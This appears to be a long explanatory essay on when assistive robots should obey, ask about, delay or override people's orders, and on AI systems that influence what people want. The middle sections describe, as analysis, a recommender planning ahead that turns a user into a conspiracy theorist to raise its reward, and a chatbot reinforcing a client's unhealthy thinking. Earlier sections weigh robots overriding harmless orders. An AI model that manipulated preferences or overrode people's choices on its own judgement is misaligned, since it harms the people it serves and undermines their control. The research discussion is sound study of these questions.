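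The robot may first disobey the customer when it has the most reason to obey. Suppose the customer orders sandwiches for sixty days, then orders a curry because a colleague let them taste one. Having tasted it, the customer is better informed than for any earlier order. But the robot gives every order the same weight, so it treats the curry as a mistake and fetches another sandwich.

A robot that modelled the person's learning would give their early orders less weight as evidence of what they will like in the long run. But it would have little reason to override those orders in the first week, when its own estimate of what they will like is also at its weakest.

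Milli and colleagues also simplify by treating each round as independent of the last, so today's action can't help anyone choose better tomorrow. Under that assumption, a robot should disobey only when its own choice is better today. But for someone still learning what they like, a lunch that is probably worse today can be worthwhile because of what they find out.

### Is another curry worth it?

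The customer enjoys the sandwich 45% of the time and, after one bad curry, gives the next one a 1/3 chance of being good. They order a sandwich. If the robot brings a curry instead, the expected loss today is $0.45 - 0.333$, or about 0.117 of a good lunch. With probability 1/3 the curry is good, which raises the customer's estimate to 0.5. They switch to curry, and each later lunch is worth 0.05 more to them. If the curry is bad, they go back to sandwiches. With $n$ lunches still to come, the expected gain is

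$$\frac{1}{3} \times 0.05 \times n - 0.117$$

This is positive when $n$ is more than seven. The robot should try the curry if the customer works there, but not if they are visiting until Friday.

The calculation assumes that 1/3 is a fair estimate, that future lunches matter as much as today's, and that the customer judges a curry the same way whether or not they ordered it. It also assumes that they stick with curry once they switch. If they would go back to sandwiches when later curries disappointed them, the trial is less risky, and five later lunches are just enough to justify it.

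The answer also depends on how much experience the estimate is based on. If the 1/3 comes from 9 good curries out of 28, another good curry would raise it only to about 0.35, so the customer would still order sandwiches after the trial.

So far, the customer doesn't mind getting something they didn't order. If being overridden bothers them as much as losing a fraction $c$ of a good lunch, the trial pays only when

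$$n > 7 + 60c$$

With $c = 0.1$, the trial is worthwhile only if more than 13 lunches follow it, and with $c = 0.5$, only if more than 37 do. If resentment of the robot reduces the customer's enjoyment of every later lunch by even 1/60 of a good lunch, the trial is never worthwhile.

A designer can't assume one value of $c$ for everyone. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) asked people to rank household robots that gave them different amounts of control. The risk of the task and how involved people wanted to be didn't fully explain their rankings. Privacy and their attachment to whatever the robot would look after also mattered.

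### Five ways to respond

Overriding is the most drastic response to an order, and the robot has several others.

| Response | What the robot does in the canteen | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Fetches the sandwich | The customer learns nothing about curry |
| Obey and mention an alternative | Fetches the sandwich and points out that they have tried only one curry | They may ignore the remark or get tired of it |
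| Ask to run a trial | Asks whether they would try a curry today | They may refuse |
| Delay | Asks them to confirm the sandwich | They will probably just confirm it |
| Override | Brings a curry | They don't get what they chose |

Asking is often better than overriding, even if the customer may say no. Suppose the customer has 50 lunches left, their dislike of being overridden is $c = 0.5$, and they would agree to a trial half the time. Overriding gains about 0.22 of a good lunch on average, while asking gains about 0.36, assuming the question doesn't annoy them. The robot can also ask again another day.

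Mentioning an alternative interferes least, but the wording matters. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test for conversational assistants, deducts 4 points from an assistant that subtly steers an important decision, for example through biased framing, and 8 from one that makes the decision or pushes hard for one choice. Telling a customer "You've had one curry, and it was a bad day for the kitchen" gives them a reason they can judge for themselves, provided it is true. "Most people prefer the curry" puts pressure on them and is weak evidence about their own taste.

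Delay helps most when the person may have given the wrong order by accident. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) analyses a robot that can ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. If the person picks the wrong one of two options 10% of the time, asking once reduces the chance of acting on a mistake to about 1%. More checks would catch more slips, but they would also take time and give the person more chances to reject a correct order by accident. With the settings in the paper's example, it is best for the robot to ask once and then obey.

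A learner who wrongly believes they prefer sandwiches will confirm an order for one every time the robot asks. Delaying the order helps only if they learn something in the meantime. Delay is most useful for orders the robot can't undo, such as giving away a sofa.

People seem to accept some refusals. In *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), 54 people read scenes in which someone gives a robot a risky order, such as lifting a crate that is too heavy for it. Their trust in the robot averaged 2.8 out of 7 when it obeyed, 6.1 when it refused out of concern for people's safety, and 6.2 when it refused and suggested a safer way. Most participants were aged 18 to 24 and lived in Ukraine. Every order was clearly dangerous, so the results are weak evidence of how people would react if a robot refused a harmless order, such as bringing a sandwich.

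Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained robots in simulation. When the robots could no longer ask for clarification or propose an alternative, the share of risky orders that ended in harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and the robots became much worse at telling which orders they should refuse. But the simulation relied on assumptions about how people react to these two responses, which the survey hadn't covered.

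### Reasons to defer

The calculation about the curry treats an order only as evidence of what the person would enjoy, but an order also carries authority. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) puts it, "A mandate is not only an inferred preference." A customer who orders a sandwich is entitled to it even if the robot can show that they would probably enjoy the curry more. The customer can also use this authority to allow experiments. If they tell the robot to surprise them on Fridays, it disobeys them by bringing the usual sandwich on a Friday.

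The robot's model may also be wrong in a way the person can't correct. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building task, sometimes no move by the person stops the robot from building the wrong shape. An order the robot has to follow would get around this problem.

Both the learner and the robot can be wrong about what the learner wants, so whether the robot should defer depends on whose mistake would be worse and who could correct it. A customer who orders the wrong lunch can order something else tomorrow. If a robot wrongly overrides the order, the customer can't correct the mistake by repeating it, because the robot has already decided to ignore that order. This favours deference on most everyday questions, at least until the robot has a good record with this person.

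Finally, people value choosing for its own sake. A robot can sometimes respect this without waiting for explicit orders. *Control Without Control* (2026) studied assistive robots, including one that fed people and decided when to offer the next bite. Participants felt in control when the robot paused while they were chewing or talking and moved when they were ready. But people can feel in control without being in control, since a robot could respond smoothly to every cue and still keep serving them the same meal.

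### Reasons to depart from an order

Safety is the clearest reason for a robot not to follow an order. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when the pedestrian light is green. A driver is about to run the red light, so the robot stays put. The owner would surely have given a different order if they had known about the car.

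A refusal is harder to justify when the person understands the danger and accepts it. For example, a surgeon may decide that a risky approach is necessary even though a medical robot objects. Slavkovik and colleagues would let people overrule a refusal that protects only themselves, but not one that protects their surroundings, because bystanders haven't agreed to the risk. They want the robot to explain every refusal so that the person can judge whether to insist. They also write that nobody should be able to force the guide dog into the road, which seems to conflict with letting people risk their own safety. The surgeon's case and the guide dog's differ in what the person knows. If someone gives an order without knowing a relevant fact, the robot should tell them and let them decide again, and it should refuse outright only when there is no time for that.

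Inexperience is harder to correct than a missing fact. The robot can tell the customer that they have tried only one curry, but not how much they would enjoy another. It might still predict that someone will regret an instruction later. A person who asks it to give away all their cookbooks after one failed dinner may well want them back. But that prediction comes from the robot's own model of the person, which might be wrong, and people can regret not being allowed to make their own mistake. The robot can follow a reversible instruction and let the person find out whether they regret it, while a short delay before an irreversible one gets most of the benefit of refusing and still leaves the decision to them.

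The robot may also have an earlier request from the same person. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. The refusal would be easier to justify if the owner had asked for it while sober.

But a learner's earlier request may simply reflect less experience. Suppose the canteen customer tells the robot in January never to bring curry again, then enjoys one at a friend's house and orders it in March. The robot should follow the later order, because it comes from new experience rather than temptation. The choice is harder when the person was equally well informed both times.

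### Helping without inferring what the person wants

All these arguments assume that the robot has some idea of what would be good for the person. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, try to do without one. They compare a good assistant to a parent who prepares a child to make important decisions instead of picking the best outcome for them. Their robot tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, which is how much the person's actions affect what happens later. They measure it by the mutual information between the person's current action $a^H$ and a future state of the world $s^+$, given the current state $s$:

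$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s)$$

If a customer orders each of four lunches equally often and always gets what they ordered, each order provides 2 bits of information about what they will eat. If the robot always brings a sandwich, the order provides none. The robot therefore has a reason to follow orders even if it knows nothing about the customer's taste.

Myers and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, with a simulated human partner. In a cramped kitchen, their robot scored 91, compared with 39 for one that tried to infer the reward and 69 for one that acted at random. In another kitchen, it learned to follow its partner's lead. It waited until the partner put an onion in an empty pot, then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full.

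The robot can help an undecided person before they have a preference to infer, by clearing obstacles and keeping choices available while they work out what they want. But this measure of empowerment depends on what the person actually does. The customer who always orders a sandwich has zero empowerment at lunch, however long the menu is, because their order is completely predictable. By this measure, keeping curry available has no benefit. Older definitions of empowerment avoid this problem by counting everything the person could do, but they are harder to calculate.

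Myers and colleagues prove that higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward in the long run, if people's goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes and any outcome is reachable eventually. The proof also assumes that the person is noisily optimal. Although the robot doesn't have to know what the person wants, the guarantee doesn't cover people who are still learning this themselves.

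*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write only the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the programmer might have a decision to make. Eighteen people worked on programming puzzles with this assistant and with an ordinary one. The new assistant made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), but 78% of the participants said they would enjoy using it more. Its rule suits a programmer who would have written the predictable lines anyway. But if a robot applied the same rule to a learner who usually has a sandwich for lunch, it would start ordering sandwiches automatically, because it would mistake the habit for a decision the learner had already made.

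Keeping options open can also conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, and an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one for that reason. Someone who has settled on a layout for their home may also want to get rid of the alternatives. A robot may need to consider other people as well. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that when a robot increases one person's empowerment, it can reduce a bystander's.

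Heitzig and Potham's version deals with some of these problems. It measures how many goals a person could reach and how reliably, and it allows for mistakes, so a longer menu isn't always better. Suppose the customer chooses by the softmax rule with $\beta = 2$, and values the lunch they want at 1 and the others at 0. With the setting Heitzig and Potham favour, the best menu has about six lunches. The customer would pick the one they want 60% of the time, compared with 40% from a menu of twelve.

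They also suggest a middle course between empowerment and assistance games. The robot would start by weighting every possible goal equally, then gradually shift towards the goals that seem to fit what the person does. A designer could choose how quickly it shifts and forgets. For a learner, a slow shift would keep curry available through the first months of sandwich orders. But if the robot treated each sandwich order as evidence against curry, it would still drop curry eventually, so it would also have to track how little curry the customer had tried.

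## Limits on influencing what people want

Influence looks harmless in the assistive bandit because what the person enjoys is fixed. The canteen customer would enjoy 70% of curries whatever they currently believe, so if a robot changes their mind about curry, we can compare their belief with that rate to see whether the robot corrected a mistake or caused one. In this model, faster learning is always better, as long as the person doesn't lose too much reward during the trials.

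A care robot might look after an 80-year-old woman who hasn't walked outdoors since a fall last autumn and says she doesn't miss it. The robot could encourage her to try. If she has always loved walking and has only forgotten how much, this case is like the canteen example. But the walks may also change what she wants. After a month she may love being outside, even though she was right in the autumn that she didn't want to go out. She would then thank the robot for encouragement that she would have called pestering back then. When preferences form or change while the robot is helping, we can't judge the help by a single reward.

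### When the person's judgement changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model for such cases, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. As in an ordinary decision process, there is a situation $s$, an action $a$ and a rule for what happens next. The model adds the person's *cognitive state* $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change both the situation and the person:

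$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can score differently in different states. If one way of acting is best under the reward functions of all the states the person could reach, the system can follow it. If no way of acting meets this condition, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*. Someone then has to decide which state's reward function should count before anyone can say what the best action is.

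In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his old self. He scores each action as follows.

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each round. Over three rounds, showing him the theories totals $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, while leaving him alone totals 30. Over two rounds, the totals are 0 and 20. A system that plans at least three rounds ahead will therefore convert him, although the original Bob would score those three rounds at −300. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over a long period have nearly the same objective, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. The robot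 that firmly corrected people's choice of tray to save itself work later made a similar trade-off.

We can conclude from the numbers that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if his two selves score things on the same scale. Even then, the objective can go wrong. Suppose a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, but after being influenced scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. They prefer to be left alone in both states. But a system that keeps influencing them gets 20 a round, compared with 5 if it had left them alone from the start, so it overrides a preference that never changed.

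An alternative is to judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start. This protects Bob if the system learns his preferences before he becomes a conspiracy theorist, because his original self scores every conspiracy theory at −100. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will keep showing him the theories, and it will convert him again if he somehow returns to his old self. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Unlike the lock-in in the canteen, it happens because the system acts to keep the preference in place.

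They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because if he still endorses the patterns, he will give the same answers. Learners are especially vulnerable to this problem because they form their first views when they have the least experience.

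An assistant that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences can even push the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. The assistant serves this ambition by getting him to write. He then dislikes the life, scoring it at −10 a round, but the assistant keeps him writing because his earlier self would have approved.

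### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a system could maximise. They differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Changes that raise later scores | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any change the person ends up approving | Converts Bob even if there is only one round |
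| Initial reward | The person at the start | Whatever the person would approve of at the start | Can freeze first views, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Keeping up with changes that would have happened anyway | Gives no credit for improving on those changes, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but their preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Help that leaves preferences alone | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |
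| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Help that pays off immediately | Can't plan, and serves clickbait because the loss of trust comes later |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, which the designer picks | Changes that this version would approve | The designer has to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Changes that every version rates at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction, as with Bob |

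The researchers conclude that each objective either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose themselves, so the examples show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Still, the systems in these examples have an exact model of how the person will react. A real robot would have to estimate those reactions, which would make its task harder.

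ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") permits some influence. If someone can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of them agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome, the system may encourage either career. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that in real situations the rule would probably often recommend doing nothing.

The rule would be especially restrictive for learners. A cognitive state includes beliefs, so the canteen customer who has had one bad curry counts as a version of themselves who prefers sandwiches, and that version vetoes a second curry. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief shouldn't normally count as a change of reward, but they point out that current methods of learning rewards from people don't separate the two.

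We can't always tell from the scores alone which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 when tired and 100 when energised, and all the scores in her case match Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet a rule based only on the scores has to treat them alike. The woman who stays indoors might resemble either Bob or Diana.

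### Parfit, Paul and Pettigrew

Philosophers have studied the same problem in people's decisions about their own lives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discussed two theories of how a person should choose. According to the present-aim theory, they should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to the aims they will have later. According to the self-interest theory, they should do what is best for them in the long run, even if it conflicts with what they want now. Derek should therefore write poetry on the present-aim theory, but not on the self-interest theory, at least if happiness is what makes his life go well. He can't settle the question by judging his life as a whole from outside time, because he makes every judgement at a particular moment in his life.

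One reply is that desires change less often than they seem to. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that assuming differences in taste had never helped explain any significant behaviour. On their view, Derek might have had the same tastes all along and been wrong about what a poet's life was like, which would make this a case of discovery. That is probably true of many disappointed poets, but not of Derek, who wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy.

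L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), asks how anyone can choose an experience that will change them. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, and they couldn't have learned this any other way. Paul's example, like Chan's, is durian. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, hearing that it "smells like dead rats" doesn't tell someone how they would value the taste. An experience is *personally* transformative if it changes someone's core preferences or goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example of both. Paul argues that people can't choose such experiences rationally in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one they value most, because they can't imagine the outcome properly and may value it differently afterwards.

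A good reply to the first half of this argument is that people can choose sensibly without knowing what something is like. They can assign probabilities to loving it and hating it, based partly on what happened to similar people, as a bandit player does with an untried arm. This works for durian, but it works less well when the experience changes the person's standards, because the probabilities don't determine whether to judge the outcome by the old standards or the new ones.

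In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Richard Pettigrew treats someone deciding whether to become a parent as choosing for a group made up of their past, present and future selves. Future selves deserve some weight because they will live with the decision, and past selves deserve some weight because they may have made sacrifices that put the person where they are today.

The difficulty is setting the weights. Suppose energised Diana gets a share $w$ of the weight and tired Diana gets the rest. A nudge is then better than no nudge when

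$$-100(1 - w) + 100w > 10(1 - w) - 100w$$

which is true when $w$ is above about 0.35. With equal weights, the trainer should nudge Diana, but the recommender should also convert Bob. Pettigrew could give Bob's later self less weight, but the calculation itself provides no reason to do so. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reconsider their weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans.

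Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* applies his account to people who steer others' choices. A common test of whether a nudge was legitimate is whether the person approves of it afterwards, but Paul and Cass Sunstein had pointed out that a nudge can pass this test just by changing the person's values. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, Pettigrew's alternative is that the person should approve both before and after. This is less strict than ParetoUD, because the approval is an overall judgement that already gives some weight to the person's other selves. The woman could dread today's walk and still, all things considered, want the robot to talk her into it.

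Most robot tasks hardly raise this problem. The canteen customer may learn something about curry from trying a second one, but it won't change what they care about in life, and they would probably approve of the trial both before and after it. The problem becomes serious when a robot stays with someone for years or affects something central to their life. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements should grow with the system's influence, so a simple model of preferences may be enough for a robot whose influence is slight and temporary. More care is needed when a robot lives with someone who sees few other people, even if each of its suggestions is small.

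### Safeguards for the care robot

A robot that plans only a short way ahead has less reason to influence people. With Bob's numbers, a system that plans two rounds ahead leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of problems, if influencing a person would raise the average score they give, a system that maximises real-time reward will do so once it plans far enough ahead. But a system with a short horizon can also miss harm that its influence causes later. Clickbait gets clicks at first but later loses users' trust, which is one reason YouTube tried longer horizons.

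It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. For example, a recommender might choose one video at a time by predicting how long the person will keep watching in that session. After repeated retraining, it can act as if it had planned the whole session. A truly short horizon serves learners badly because it discourages exploration. The woman's first walk will probably be cold and tiring, so a care robot that plans one day ahead would never suggest it.

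Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, review objectives that remove a recommender's incentive to change people's preferences. One bases recommendations on the preferences the user would have had without the system. Another penalises a recommender for changes that random recommendations wouldn't have caused. Objectives like these could remove the care robot's incentive to make the woman easier to please, for example by discouraging her from wanting visitors. But some people want their tastes to change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. A robot that isn't rewarded for such changes has no incentive to help him, or to suggest walks that the woman would enjoy only after they had changed her tastes.

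Kanwal and Tran would allow a limited amount of change. They compare the person's expected preferences under the robot's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and limit the total distance between them:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right) \le B$$

Kanwal and Tran also limit how much the robot can change the person in one step. How much change counts depends heavily on the baseline, which is the alternative the robot is compared with. If the alternative is no robot, the woman stays indoors, and any new interest in walking counts towards the limit. If the alternative is a good physiotherapist who would also have encouraged her, that interest might not count at all. Kanwal and Tran leave designers to choose the baseline, the limit and the measure of distance, and they haven't tested the idea in an experiment.

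If the robot needs the woman's consent, it can't wheel her outside without asking. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask whether they are comfortable with that. They compare this to film classifications, which warn viewers before they watch. But by Paul's argument, the woman can't fully know what she is agreeing to if the walks will change how she feels about walking. Spizzirri (2026) raises another problem in *The Specification Trap*. People may consent because they trust a system that built up their trust to make them easier to assist. For example, a lonely woman might agree to a walk because she has grown attached to the robot.

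Requiring consent has a drawback when people are still learning what they want, because they tend to refuse what they underrate, as the players in the fruit game did. If the robot treats a person's first refusal to take a walk as final, she may never find out whether she would enjoy it, but if it asks every morning until she gives in, her consent means very little.

Requiring disclosure restricts the robot less. The robot can tell her that it is suggesting a walk because she might come to enjoy going out, and that her daughter asked it to. This prevents hidden motives, such as those of a company that profits from keeping its customers mistaken. It doesn't prevent all manipulation, because people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works, as Ashton and Franklin point out. The robot also has to tell the truth. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system shouldn't make the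 factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate, so the robot couldn't promise her that she won't fall.

Even a truthful robot may influence a person in ways its designer didn't intend. In a follow-up experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded a question to favour one way of judging routes, but people's answers shifted significantly towards the other.

A short trial that she can stop at any point limits what she risks by agreeing. The robot could suggest a five-minute walk to the bench outside the front door. Some effects of the trial can't be undone, though. A fall could do lasting damage, so the robot needs a dry path, an arm for her to hold and her doctor's approval. If she comes to enjoy the walks, she also can't choose to go back to not minding a day indoors, and during a winter when she can't go out, she might be less content than if she had never started. Short trials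 can also mislead a learner, because five cold minutes reveal little about what a summer of walks would be like.

The robot can also ask the woman how she would like her preferences to develop. Ashton and Franklin call a preference about one's own preferences a *meta-preference*. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys something but wishes they didn't. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that Facebook could ask people how much time they would want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. If the woman says she wishes she still enjoyed going out, her own wish gives the robot a reason to encourage her. The robot can also use her answer to distinguish her case from Bob's, which it couldn't do using the scores.

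This safeguard also has limits. Ashton and Franklin warn that a system could change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with apparent permission. Companies may not want to respect an answer that reduces their profits. Some answers would be wrong to act on, such as a wish to care less about eating. Meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary preferences, but a serious illness can change them, so what she said before her fall may be out of date. A learner may also have no answer yet, and a robot that waits for one could deprive her of the experience she needs to form it.

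For this woman, the robot should begin by asking how she feels about no longer going out. If she would like to enjoy it again, or isn't sure, it can explain why it is asking and offer the walk to the bench. If she refuses, it can ask again when something relevant changes, such as the weather or her strength. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether a changed preference should count depends on how the change came about. If she later says she loves walking, the robot should give that more weight if it followed walks she agreed to than if it followed weeks of reminders. Her doctor may have medical reasons to recommend walking, which the robot can pass on. But if she understands those reasons and is content to stay indoors, it should stop suggesting walks, even if it predicts she would come to love them.

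## Testing whether the help worked

If the woman tells her care robot that she is glad of the walks, that doesn't prove the robot helped her. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the computer generated the rewards, so the researchers could calculate how much each robot reduced regret. COSHOP gives every simulated customer a target item for the same reason. Nobody has a list of a real person's true rewards, and someone who is still learning doesn't know them either.

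### What satisfaction ratings miss

The usual substitute is to ask people how satisfied they are. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such ratings match what people actually get. In the study, 200 people, each with a requirement such as 8K resolution, shopped through a chatbot for products whose features were hidden. Half used a chatbot trained on ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of the conversation, and the other half used one trained on ratings that simulated customers gave after learning how their purchase had turned out.

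| Chatbot trained on | Rating after the chat (1–5) | Rating once the outcome was known | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The chatbots would have seemed equally good from the first rating alone. The experimenters could tell buyers at once whether a product met the requirements because they had set them. A canteen customer has to eat the lunch to find out whether it meets theirs, and even then learns nothing about the lunches they didn't order.

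Ratings also depend on expectations. According to a theory described in *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025), people are satisfied when a robot does at least as well as they expected. A robot could therefore raise its ratings by telling customers beforehand that today's curry is only average. The effect may be small. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of chatbot search, found a correlation of only 0.17 between satisfaction and how often answers exceeded expectations. *Expectation setting and personality attribution in HRI* even found that people rated a robot higher when they had expected a lot from it. Since high expectations could raise or lower ratings, a researcher should measure expectations beforehand, as *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) recommends, and describe the robot to everyone in the same words.

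A robot can also make people happier by narrowing their options, and sometimes this really helps. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) found that people playing a wildfire-fighting game scored higher when an AI system limited which actions they could take, beating both unaided players and the AI playing alone. The game's score showed that nothing important had been lost. But if a robot cuts a lunch menu from twelve dishes to three, the customer may enjoy the easier choice and give the robot a high rating, even if it removed the dish they would have liked best.

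Ratings can miss real benefits too. The people who learned to steer a robot arm gave better commands when it was teaching them, but didn't notice any improvement.

### Skilled agents and successful teams

In a game with known payoffs, researchers can calculate regret for real people. For *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018), Pandya, Huang and colleagues recruited 52 people online to play six slot machines that paid 0 to 4 points a pull. Two of the researchers, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, also worked on the assistive bandit. Everyone played 30 pulls alone and 30 with each of four software agents, in varying order. In each round with an agent, the player named a machine, saw the agent's suggestion and then chose freely. In the assistive bandit, the robot makes the final choice instead.

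Two of the agents were epsilon-greedy, choosing at random 10% or 90% of the time. The other two were upper confidence bound algorithms. One was *horizon-aware*, meaning that it explored less as the game ran out. In round $n$, it suggested the machine with the highest value of

$$\bar\mu_i + \gamma \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar\mu_i$ is the machine's average so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the team has tried it, and $\gamma$ falls from 1 to 0 over the game. The ordinary version keeps $\gamma$ at 1.

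Playing alone, the horizon-aware agent had a regret of 22 points, the ordinary version 23, and the greedy ones 36 and 40. People alone averaged 23. Only the horizon-aware agent improved people's results, and together they did better than either did alone. Its solo score was only 1 point better than the ordinary version's, but its teams did 6 points better than the ordinary version's teams. The greedy agent that rarely chose at random was 13 points worse than the ordinary version when playing alone, but their teams did about equally well. The agent that played best alone also made the best team, but how well an agent played alone didn't predict how much it would help.

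The agent's suggestions mainly affected players' later choices. Players switched to a suggestion only about once per game, so counting accepted suggestions would have missed most of the influence. Without help, players took 5.4 pulls on average to choose a machine that the horizon-aware agent would have suggested, compared with fewer than 2 when they could see its suggestions.

Pandya and colleagues think people do best with an agent that explores the way they do. Of the 21 players who explored early and then settled, 57% got their best score with the horizon-aware agent. Of the 31 who kept exploring, 16% did best with the horizon-aware agent and 39% with the mostly greedy one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers sorted the players by hand after seeing how they played, and luck matters a lot in a single game of 30 pulls.

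The experimenters also set the payoffs, so the study tests whether an agent can help people learn those payoffs rather than what they enjoy.

### Three weeks with a guide robot

In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) studied a preference that people actually had to work out for themselves. Five blind people and one person with low vision, aged 18 to 69, followed a suitcase-shaped guide robot through a museum for about an hour once a week for three weeks. When people or objects blocked the way, participants could speak up themselves or press a button to have the robot say "Excuse me, please move" or ask for help. Actors staged some of the blockages, and ordinary visitors caused others.

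The table shows how often each person left the talking to the robot. The counts are calculated from the percentages and numbers of alerts that Hata and colleagues report.

| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| P2 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 25 of 27 |
| P3 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| P4 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 8 |
| P5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
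| P6 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 11 |

P1, a 21-year-old man, rejected the robot's help at first. He said he had always wanted to do the same things as sighted people and saw no reason to rely on a robot for something he could do himself. In the second week the museum was crowded and noisy, people often couldn't hear him, and he let the robot speak more than half the time. In the third week he mostly spoke for himself again. Afterwards he said the robot would be useful in crowded or complex places, such as a shopping mall.

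His case is enough to show that a first session can give the wrong idea of what someone will want later. A robot that had treated his first answer as settled would have stopped offering to speak. But a study of six people is too small to show how common such changes are. Hata and colleagues defend the sample size by citing research that about five users reveal most usability problems, but finding faults in a device takes far fewer people than estimating how preferences change. They also describe three personality types, but six people are weak evidence for them.

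The causes are also uncertain because the study had no comparison group, and the obstacles and crowds differed from week to week. Participants agreed more strongly over time that the robot should do the asking, but the interviewers had reminded them of their earlier answers and asked whether their views had changed, which may have encouraged them to report a change.

P1's choices look more like discovery than habituation (simply getting used to the robot). Habituation should have made him use the robot more each week, but he used it when it was noisy and then largely stopped. He may have discovered that the robot's voice carries better than his, which is a fact about the robot rather than about his taste. P5 fits habituation better, since he said he had grown accustomed to the robot and trusted it more. A later study could separate the two by having everyone walk through both a quiet corridor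 and a noisy hall each week. Someone who had discovered that the robot helps in noise would use it more in the hall, while someone getting used to it would probably use it more in both.

### Why agreement afterwards is weak evidence

If a robot tells a person what it thinks they prefer and asks whether that is right, a yes may be weak evidence that it is. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows this using *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain their choice.

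Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One person had chosen a reasonable answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped reply, as this one did. Another 34.5% still fitted the original choice, and 35.5% were too vague to tell.

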